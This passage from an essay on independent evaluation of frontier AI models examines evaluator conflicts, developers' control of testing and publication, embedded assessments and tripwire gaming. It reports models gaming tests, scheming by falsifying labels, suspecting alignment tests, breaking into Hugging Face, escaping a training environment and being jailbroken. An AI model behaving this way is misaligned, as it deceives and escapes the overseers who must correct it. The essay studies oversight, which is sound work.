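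The best reply to concerns about these ties is that evaluators who have them have published findings critical of those developers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR also published weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. These findings are hard to explain if METR simply does what its contacts at the companies want.

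Published criticisms rule out complete capture, but not a milder bias. An evaluator might publish nine criticisms and soften a tenth without outsiders knowing. Developers may also welcome some criticism, since a report that finds no faults isn't convincing. A gap in an argument or a bug in a monitor causes a company some embarrassment and takes some engineering to fix. Such findings don't show how the same evaluator would act if its finding could stop a training run worth billions of dollars.

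### Looking for bias in the results

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns conflicts of interest, meaning who paid whom, who owns shares and who used to work where. Showing bias would require evidence that evaluators reached different conclusions because of those ties. The ICML study of evaluators' funding did not establish that the money had changed any findings.

The small number of assessments would make such a study difficult. In an invented example, evaluators with no conflict find 20% of borderline models to be over a threshold, and evaluators with a conflict find only 10%. That would be a severe bias, since it would hide half of the crossings. A study with the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) would need this many assessments of each kind:

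(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.1² ≈ 196

That makes almost 400 assessments in all. The ICML study found fewer than half that many outside evaluations. These covered many different dangers, and most probably didn't concern a borderline case. Even a large bias could therefore go unnoticed in the published record, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

More data of the same kind would not fully solve the problem either, because developers choose their evaluators. If a company hired its favourite evaluator for its safest models, that evaluator would report fewer dangers and look biased even if it were not. A fairer comparison would have two evaluators with different ties to the developer assess the same model, with the same access and without seeing each other's work.

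Individual cases are sometimes easier to judge, if the evaluator publishes enough of its record. When METR (2026) updated its review of Anthropic's report to reflect changes it expected the company to make, it published both versions with an appendix on the differences. Readers who suspect that METR softened its conclusions can compare the two.

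## How much do developers control what is tested and published?

An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer still needs the developer's cooperation. The developer decides whom to invite, which version of the model to supply, which risks to cover, how long testing lasts and what internal data to share. It usually has some say over what evaluators publish, and it decides what to do about their findings. Each of these decisions can change the conclusion that reaches the public, even if every number in the report is correct.

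In 2024 METR described its early tests of developers' models as informal and said they were not audits. Outside testing has become more formal since then, but developers still set most of the terms.

### Choosing the evaluators

METR and Apollo examine unreleased models because developers ask them to. Inspectors in some other industries don't need an invitation. A bank, for example, can't turn away its examiner and ask for one it prefers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists nuclear power, banking and meat production among these industries, and cites American laws that provide for on-site inspection.

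Developers can also control which individuals do the testing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, discloses that OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible before giving someone access to unreleased models, but a former employee who had criticised OpenAI in public could be rejected as a confidentiality risk even if they knew where to look for problems.

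The developer usually chooses the date too. With enough notice, a company could repair a gap in its monitoring the week before the evaluators arrive. The evaluators would then truthfully report that the monitoring works, even if it had failed for most of the year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists unannounced visits as one option for the future.

### Supplying the model

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before its release, so outsiders may test something different from the final product. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3, released in April 2025, received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. Apollo had only an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 when it found the model unusually deceptive, so its result doesn't show how often the released model deceived people.

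An outside report can mislead when the released product differs from the version tested. It makes the product look worse than it is if the developer fixed a fault after the test, and better if later training introduced one.

The same problem affects the safeguards around a model, as the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well OpenAI's safeguards stopped the model from helping with cyberattacks. In six hours of expert work, the institute found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the testers used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build software that reapplied the method at each step of a long task.

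OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. It also said other outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not run the tests it needed to verify this. The government's published finding therefore described safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and the public had only OpenAI's account of the new ones.

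Blocking every known jailbreak also doesn't show that the safeguards will hold, because attackers will look for new ones. It would be more useful to know how long experts would have needed to break the final safeguards. A second attempt by the institute, even one lasting only six hours, would have provided some evidence. Transformer concluded that "we do not know if GPT-5.5 is actually safe to release", but acknowledged that the new safeguards might hold and that OpenAI also monitored requests and banned suspicious accounts. That seems a fair reading of the public evidence at the time.

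### Setting the scope

OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that the institute used in this test. The jailbreak worked on them, so OpenAI gained nothing from choosing the list. The choice would have mattered more if the testers had failed, because a jailbreak might still have worked on requests OpenAI had left out.

OpenAI also advises outside testers on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to include at least one set of runs through Codex. It found, for example, that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the surrounding software condensed earlier parts of the task so that the model could keep track of them. A tester who didn't know this would have underestimated the model. Evaluators have good reason to take such advice, because it tends to raise scores for dangerous abilities, which is against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest.

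Choosing which risks to test is a more serious form of control. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A developer knows a good deal about where its problems lie, so its suggestions are valuable, but it could also use that knowledge to steer evaluators away from those problems.

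A narrow scope can produce a finding that is true but sounds broader than it is. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR sets its own priorities within that run. If it finds nothing alarming, a headline might say that METR found OpenAI's models well aligned, though METR would have learned little about models from other runs.

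### Limiting the time

METR said that it had relatively little time to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, before OpenAI released them in April 2025. It expected that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores. It also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR also said that capability testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

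A short test of capabilities usually favours release, because it tends to leave a larger elicitation gap. A company may cause this unintentionally by fixing the release date first and giving the testers whatever time remains.

Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of these mentions and the short access period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

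Time also affects whether testers see rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 0.17% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − 0.0017)ⁿ. This is about 60% for 300 runs and less than 1% for 3,000. Computers can produce 3,000 runs quickly, but testers need time to design realistic situations and read the suspicious results.

### Showing internal data

Honest testers can reach a different conclusion if they see only a model's final answers than if they also read its reasoning. In one of Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5, the model learned that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It still answered every question correctly in two versions of the test, which suggested that it wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being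 tested, compared with 0% of comparison samples.

Apollo could therefore warn readers not to be too reassured by the perfect scores. Without access to the reasoning, it would have honestly reported the same scores but had less reason to urge caution. OpenAI says METR and Apollo have used this kind of access in its evaluations since GPT-5, released in August 2025.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had a harder time investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026 but, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Investigators in this position can establish a lot from the records they receive, but they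 can't easily tell whether an important one is missing.

METR had better access for its review of four companies, published in May 2026. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies let METR read their internal models' raw reasoning. METR did not tie the review to any product release, but it still depended on the companies to describe their internal practices accurately.

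### Permission to publish

OpenAI has disclosed more than most companies about its contracts with outside testers. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that testers sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Reviewing for accuracy can prevent mistakes, but people often disagree about what a test result means, and a developer whose approval is required can present its own interpretation as a correction.

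Under the sample terms, approval must be in writing. Confidential information includes the evaluator's own work and any output from a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. The contract's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator may need permission even to describe the restrictions.

Under the rule about unreleased models, if an evaluator's results were so alarming that OpenAI cancelled a release, those results would stay confidential unless OpenAI agreed to publish them. The tests with the greatest effect could therefore be missing from the public record, which would consist mainly of tests on models that OpenAI had judged fit to release. Readers could easily conclude that outside testers hardly ever find anything serious enough to stop a release.

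The contract lets OpenAI block a report, but OpenAI has approved some unflattering ones, including Apollo's on o1, which found that the model could scheme in simple ways. Outsiders can't tell how many reports it has blocked, if any.

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. This let companies control the release of confidential facts while METR controlled the conclusions, although readers can judge those conclusions only if they see enough of the evidence.

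Some newer agreements let evaluators tell readers about redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

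Developers can also ask evaluators to delay publication. One of the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 was that it should have a chance to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly follow a similar rule, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But people may then rely on a faulty model for weeks without knowing, and by the time they read about the fault, the developer can call it old news. The case for waiting is weaker for faults that outsiders can't exploit, such as a weakness in how a company trains its models.

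### Acting on the findings

A developer that allows testing and publishes the results may still do nothing about them. OpenAI responded to the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but as Transformer pointed out, companies have no obligation to listen to the institutes that test their models. A government institute that tested a model before release may have had no say in the release and may have left important questions open, but readers who learn of the testing may assume that the institute approved the model.

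OpenAI handled this better in 2025 with gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify. The company trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve, and asked outsiders to review its methods. It changed the final experiments on their advice. OpenAI could still reject recommendations, but it published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so outsiders could judge its reasons.

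As another partial remedy, Transluce's agreement provides that the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's complete findings without redactions. At least one group with some authority over the company will therefore see evidence that the public can't. The terms don't specify what the committee must do with the findings.

### The embedded arrangements of late 2026

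Embedding evaluators in a company should reduce several of these problems, because they can see more and follow up on surprises. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

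On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives some of the terms for Apollo's team. The arrangements differ considerably:

| Arrangement | Scope | Staff and duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices | Six people, on a continuing basis | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | METR publishes its results. Anthropic can redact sensitive information |
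| OpenAI with Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Two reports. OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information |
| OpenAI with METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run. The two have provisionally agreed on a test of monitoring | Two assessments planned | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes, subject to OpenAI's rules on redaction and delay |
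| OpenAI with Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, with staff OpenAI has approved | A handful of models and their reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions. No results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying models' internal workings | A group of interpretability researchers | Models' internal workings, through Goodfire's own software | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some |

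OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication and to redact confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can request the redaction of evidence that supports a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions.

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks more like technical help than scrutiny, since its findings go mainly to the staff whose work it examines. Mowshowitz thought it resembled contract work. The help may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't expect the same kind of report from Goodfire as from METR.

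Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and can ask for more access during it. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a modest incentive to agree. However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will examine at least one such model. If that model behaved much worse than the released ones, Transluce would have to leave those results out of its public report.

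#### Apollo's rule on employee conversations

Apollo's evaluators can talk to OpenAI employees, but they can publish what they hear only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or they have independent evidence for it. If OpenAI refuses to give a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This has a reasonable purpose. An employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, so a casual remark shouldn't become a published finding without a check. Apollo can still use the remark to decide what to investigate.

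The rule works less well for unrecorded information. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting. Apollo probably couldn't prove this independently, so it would need OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing story about itself. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers would have to guess what it was.

OpenAI has also approved a list of employees for Apollo to speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to raise a concern quietly would therefore have a reason not to contact Apollo.

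### Do OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Many AI safety researchers thought November's programme fell well short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

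Von Arx objects that evaluators need other people to tell them what they have missed. An evaluator can request a document only after learning that it exists, and colleagues' conversations are one of the main ways an ordinary employee finds out. The limits on documents and on conversations therefore make each other worse.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and had a way to get official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord, which are less than Altman had promised.

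Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily and the evaluators were credible. But he argued that the agreements did not meet the pledge, and worried that OpenAI's failure to mention it was a sign of retreat.

The critics are right about the current terms. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", and it has no obvious reason to understate what OpenAI gave it. The programme still goes well beyond the usual outside test, in which evaluators send questions to a finished model over the internet. It is too early to say that Altman has broken the promise, because OpenAI calls this a first phase and the two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027. If the next agreements have similar limits, it will be harder to attribute those limits to an early phase.

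Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily give the public more information. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to an employee's than Transluce's is at OpenAI, yet Anthropic withheld much of what METR learned. This is partly because an evaluator who sees more secrets learns more that the company wants to redact.

### The case for testing during training

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that this is too late.

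Some of the worst harm could happen before release. Developers use new models internally, sometimes for months, to write code and do research. A misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. Testing the finished model a week before launch would not prevent this. Apollo notes that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than final testing.

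The danger also depends on whether the company using the model monitors all its agents and investigates every warning. The same model may be fairly safe with these precautions and dangerous without them, and a tester who has access only to the model can't tell whether the company takes them.

Apollo's remaining reason is that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in the final version hard to interpret. Earlier checkpoints can help. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a person or program) scores the model's work and rewards some behaviour. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to get high scores from the grader, and the two can look identical at the end of training.

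Apollo and OpenAI examined how models changed during this process and found that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed likely to reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. A test of the final checkpoint might have detected this tendency but could not have shown that training was strengthening it. Knowing about the trend is useful to a developer because it shows which part of the process needs to change.

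The argument is convincing against relying on final tests alone but weaker on what embedded evaluators would achieve. Final testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, but a few outsiders inside OpenAI might have missed it too, since they could have been studying a different model at the time. Apollo also has a professional interest in the conclusion, because it was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it made the argument.

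Final tests are necessary in any event because the public uses the final model with its final safeguards. The institute could not test GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Even evaluators who had followed every stage of its training would have needed to check the launch version.

### Why developers set limits

There are good reasons for some limits. Evaluators may need a model without refusals, which the company must guard against theft, and they may learn about weaknesses that would help an attacker. These risks are a reason to control how evaluators work, and they can be a reason to give evaluators more access on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that a company can apply stronger physical security to people in its own offices than to people working remotely.

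Trade secrets are harder to protect when evaluators work on site, because they will come across information unrelated to the evaluation. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete closely, and its staff can't forget what they learn at one company when they visit the other. Companies can supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated projects and restrict what they take out of the building. They can also require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor, as OpenAI's protocols do. Refusing to show evaluators how a model was trained would also protect secrets, but it would weaken the assessment more.

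Customer privacy is a legitimate concern when evaluators want to see how people use a model. Transcripts may contain medical details or a client's business plans, and OpenAI's sample contract treats information about its customers as confidential. A company can reduce the problem by removing names or leaving out sensitive transcripts. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold records of the company's own AI agents, and those records are more important evidence about risks from internal use.

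Evaluations also take up staff time. Engineers have to explain their systems to the evaluators, often just before a release, when they are busiest. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact would save some of that time. A company with billions of dollars to spend on training can presumably pay for the rest, but it may not be able to spare the few people who understand a particular system.

Developers may also fear that evaluators will discover misconduct and expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity. For the public, discovering misconduct is one of the main reasons to have evaluators, so it matters that OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The rule will be hard to enforce, though, because almost any embarrassing finding about a company's internal systems will rest on confidential facts. OpenAI could cite confidentiality when its real reason for wanting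 a redaction is that the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo would have to decide whether to believe it.

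## What happens to measurement when a result could stop training?

A developer's control over testing matters most when the result could hurt it badly. A high score on an ordinary benchmark is good news, but a high score on a test attached to a tripwire could halt the company's training for weeks. Social scientists noticed long before AI that attaching consequences to a measurement tends to distort it, and two versions of this observation are now called laws.

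### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave his observation its familiar general wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

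In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell made the related point that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. For example, teachers who need high test scores may drill pupils for the test. The scores then rise faster than the pupils' knowledge, and the lessons get worse.

A tripwire test uses a proxy for an ability that nobody can safely test directly. Under Goodhart's law, the score can become a worse guide to that ability once developers have a reason to keep it low. A developer could train its model to do badly on the kinds of questions in the test while leaving the dangerous ability mostly intact. Campbell's law also covers damage to the testing itself, since staff may learn which findings cause trouble and stop looking for them.

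Unlike with school tests, the pressure with tripwires is usually towards a low score, and the developer often sets, runs and marks the test. Companies also have some reason to want high scores, because they want customers to know how well their models write software, and much of the same skill helps with hacking and AI research. A company that advertises a model's excellent programming would find it awkward to report that the model is mediocre at hacking. Biological weapons tests have no such check, because few customers would pay for the dangerous capabilities.

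Neither law implies that every test with consequences is worthless. The damage to a test depends on the size of the stakes, the room for discretion and the chance that somebody will notice.

### Eliciting less

The easiest way to get a low score is to stop trying to raise it once it is comfortably low. This doesn't require sabotage, since there is always a release date to meet and testers can never try every prompt.

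In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's capabilities was low, and began to track gaps in elicitation.

The same review contains evidence that points the other way. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three to six months to avoid rushed work.

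Anthropic also dropped a rule of thumb of using 1% of computing power for elicitation. It now required its testers to match the effort they would expect from an adversary, because specific methods go out of date. The new standard could easily demand more work than the old one. But an outsider with access to a company's accounts could check whether it had used 1% much more easily than whether it had tried as hard as an adversary would.

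Under-elicitation happened at Anthropic, which had one of the strictest policies of the time. This doesn't show that anyone there held back because of what a high score would trigger, and a company trying to hide weak tests would be unlikely to publish a list of them.

### Choosing the favourable analysis

Testers must decide which tasks to include, how to treat broken runs and what counts as a success. Suppose that a model's true score is exactly at the trigger, and that each analysis has a standard error of 5 points. The developer has five independent analyses, all equally defensible, and reports the lowest. On average, the lowest of five such results falls 1.163 standard errors below the true value:

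5 × 1.163 ≈ 5.8 points below the trigger

The developer would report a crossing only if all five results came out above the trigger, and the chance of that is ½⁵, or about 3%. The effect grows with the number of analyses:

| Analyses to choose from | Lowest result, on average | Chance of reporting a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the trigger | 50% |
| 2 | 2.8 points below | 25% |
| 5 | 5.8 points below | 3% |
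| 10 | 7.7 points below | 0.1% |

A more dangerous model could also go undetected. If its true score were 5 points above the trigger, a single analysis would put it below the trigger 16% of the time, and the lowest of five analyses would do so 58% of the time.

A team can underreport crossings without planning to. It might accept any result below the trigger, but look for a mistake whenever a result is above it and then try another reasonable analysis. If the team stops after five attempts, it will report a crossing only when all five results are above the trigger, which is exactly as rarely as a team that deliberately picks the lowest of five.

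Real analyses usually share much of their data, so they are not independent and the effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the lowest of five would average about 4.1 points below the trigger, and the developer would report a crossing about 17% of the time. The extra analyses do harm only if somebody chooses among them after seeing the results. If the five analyses were independent, a developer that published them all and averaged them would cut the standard error from 5 points to 2.2.

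The choice can matter far more in practice. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating.

Committing to an analysis in advance is the standard protection against bias, and Anthropic has loosened that commitment. Its first policy specified the tests beforehand, and the board was to approve them. The record of earlier changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, since fixed tests soon become outdated when the technology changes quickly, but the change also gives the company more analyses to choose from.

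No public evidence shows a developer picking the lowest of several results to stay under a tripwire. That is only mildly reassuring, because the evidence would be in analyses the developer never published.

### Rewriting the threshold

A developer can also change the rule instead of the result. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, expected Anthropic and its rivals to do this whenever a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless. He also expected them to act if a model was obviously risky but technically below the threshold.

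Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. It publishes a record of the changes, which makes it easier to criticise than companies that explain less. Besides the rewrite of February 2026, these changes bear most directly on its thresholds and safeguards:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | The case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model able to survive and copy itself without human help would prompt more tests, and no longer automatically require stronger safeguards | At the level first considered, this ability did not justify the stronger safeguards | A firm consequence became a further round of assessment |
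| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels | A model could approach the next level before its tests were ready |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security at the ASL-3 level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | The main dangers at that level did not depend on employees stealing a model | The company relaxed the standard about a week before first applying it |
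| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons now concerns models that can replace scarce experts | This better matches the threat | It leaves out other routes to a weapon |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI progress must speed up overall to cross the research threshold. It is not enough that progress would have been much slower without AI | Steady progress does not suggest that a runaway acceleration has begun | AI could be doing a great deal of the research without triggering the rule |

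Mowshowitz made the criticism of version 3.3, though he thought the new wording described a reasonable main scenario. He found the revised AI research threshold harder to understand but acceptable.

Some changes loosened the policy, but version 2.0 added a threshold for AI research, and version 2.1 added one for help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Most of Anthropic's reasons for the changes are plausible individually. The timing is harder to defend, particularly in May 2025, because a company that is about to apply a standard knows which parts will be difficult to meet.

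Banning companies from ever loosening their rules would not solve the problem because, as Mowshowitz points out, they would then have to start with lax ones. He would instead require much stronger justification for changes, especially those made in response to an imminent event, and would have companies accept some real disadvantages even when a rule has come to look foolish.

#### Anthropic's commitment to pause

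The most disputed change was to the commitment to pause training. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced this with a much narrower duty to delay that depends on what Anthropic's rivals are doing.

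Anthropic gave three reasons. Its test results had fallen into a "zone of ambiguity", too uncertain to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone. As an example, it cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

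Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz considered oversimplified but not wrong.

The critics have the stronger argument about the promise itself. A commitment to pause matters mainly when rivals are close behind, because pausing could then lose a company its lead, and Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have rivals. It says it had hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time models reached the higher levels. That explains why it made the promise, but people who relied on the promise had no reason to think it depended on this hope.

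For measurement, though, it was better for Anthropic to drop the duty to pause openly than to keep it and test less thoroughly, which would have given outsiders a worse test and a false sense of security. Lowering the stakes also gives staff less reason to want a particular result. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in version 3.0, found that the August 2026 report disclosed much alarming information that the company had no obligation to reveal. This fits the idea that developers are franker when less follows automatically from what they say, but it is only one reader's judgement of one report, and nobody outside the company knows what it left out.

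#### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The rationale, much like Anthropic's, is that strict safeguards at one company do little to reduce total risk if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. Critics of such clauses see a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions, which include announcing the change and remaining more protective than the rival, would slow that race but might not stop it.

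The clause creates another measurement in which OpenAI has a stake. Under the framework, OpenAI itself decides whether the rival's system is dangerous enough to count. The incentive here is reversed, since OpenAI would gain flexibility by finding that a competitor's model was highly capable and poorly protected. It would have to make that judgment without the competitor's internal data. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

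### Replacing a saturated test with judgement

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily. Anthropic could no longer use these tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high either. The company supported a large wet-lab trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

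Once scores stop distinguishing one model from another, people have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had saturated most of the automated tests of AI research ability, so Anthropic based its finding that the model had not crossed the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

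These employees probably knew more than anyone else about what the model could do in real research. They also knew what a "yes" would mean for the company, and many AI company employees own shares in their employer. Outsiders can't rerun their opinions the way they could rerun a test. Sixteen colleagues who use the same tools and talk to one another are also less informative than sixteen independent judges.

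A developer with billions of dollars can afford to write a harder test instead of relying on judgement. But the new test may saturate within months, and some abilities can't be tested at all. Anthropic has said that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and this difficulty is behind the later dispute over whether the company's progress had doubled. Using judgement is therefore not evidence of bad faith, but it shifts the pressure from test scores to people's opinions, where it is harder to see.

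### Has a test result ever halted a training run?

No evaluation result is known to have halted a training run by itself. A developer could have stopped one privately, but the public cases all involve something else:

| Date | What the developer delayed or restricted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2026 | OpenAI: some internal work with Astra | Results of internal evaluations |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra |
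| September 2026 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training of its most powerful models | A model escaped from a restricted training environment |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

OpenAI's August slowdown came closest to a result stopping training. Li (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, reported that internal evaluations over a few days had shown significant advances in Astra's coding and hacking abilities. But OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for its wider slowdown, and Sam Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. The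 evidence about Astra therefore seems to have helped delay the training of its successors more than its own.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes a September decision to hold back a release, not to stop training. OpenAI did pause training that month, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of its internet access. Anthropic's training delay in November followed neither a test nor an incident. Dario Amodei called it a way for the company to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

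So far, break-ins and escapes have done more than scores to stop training. One likely reason is that it is harder to dispute that a model broke into another company's computers than that it crossed a threshold. The drawback of waiting for incidents is that tripwires are supposed to stop training before anything goes wrong.

### Pressures on outside evaluators

An outside evaluator may fear losing the developer's cooperation if it reports a bad result, especially one that could halt training, even though it has no training run of its own at stake.

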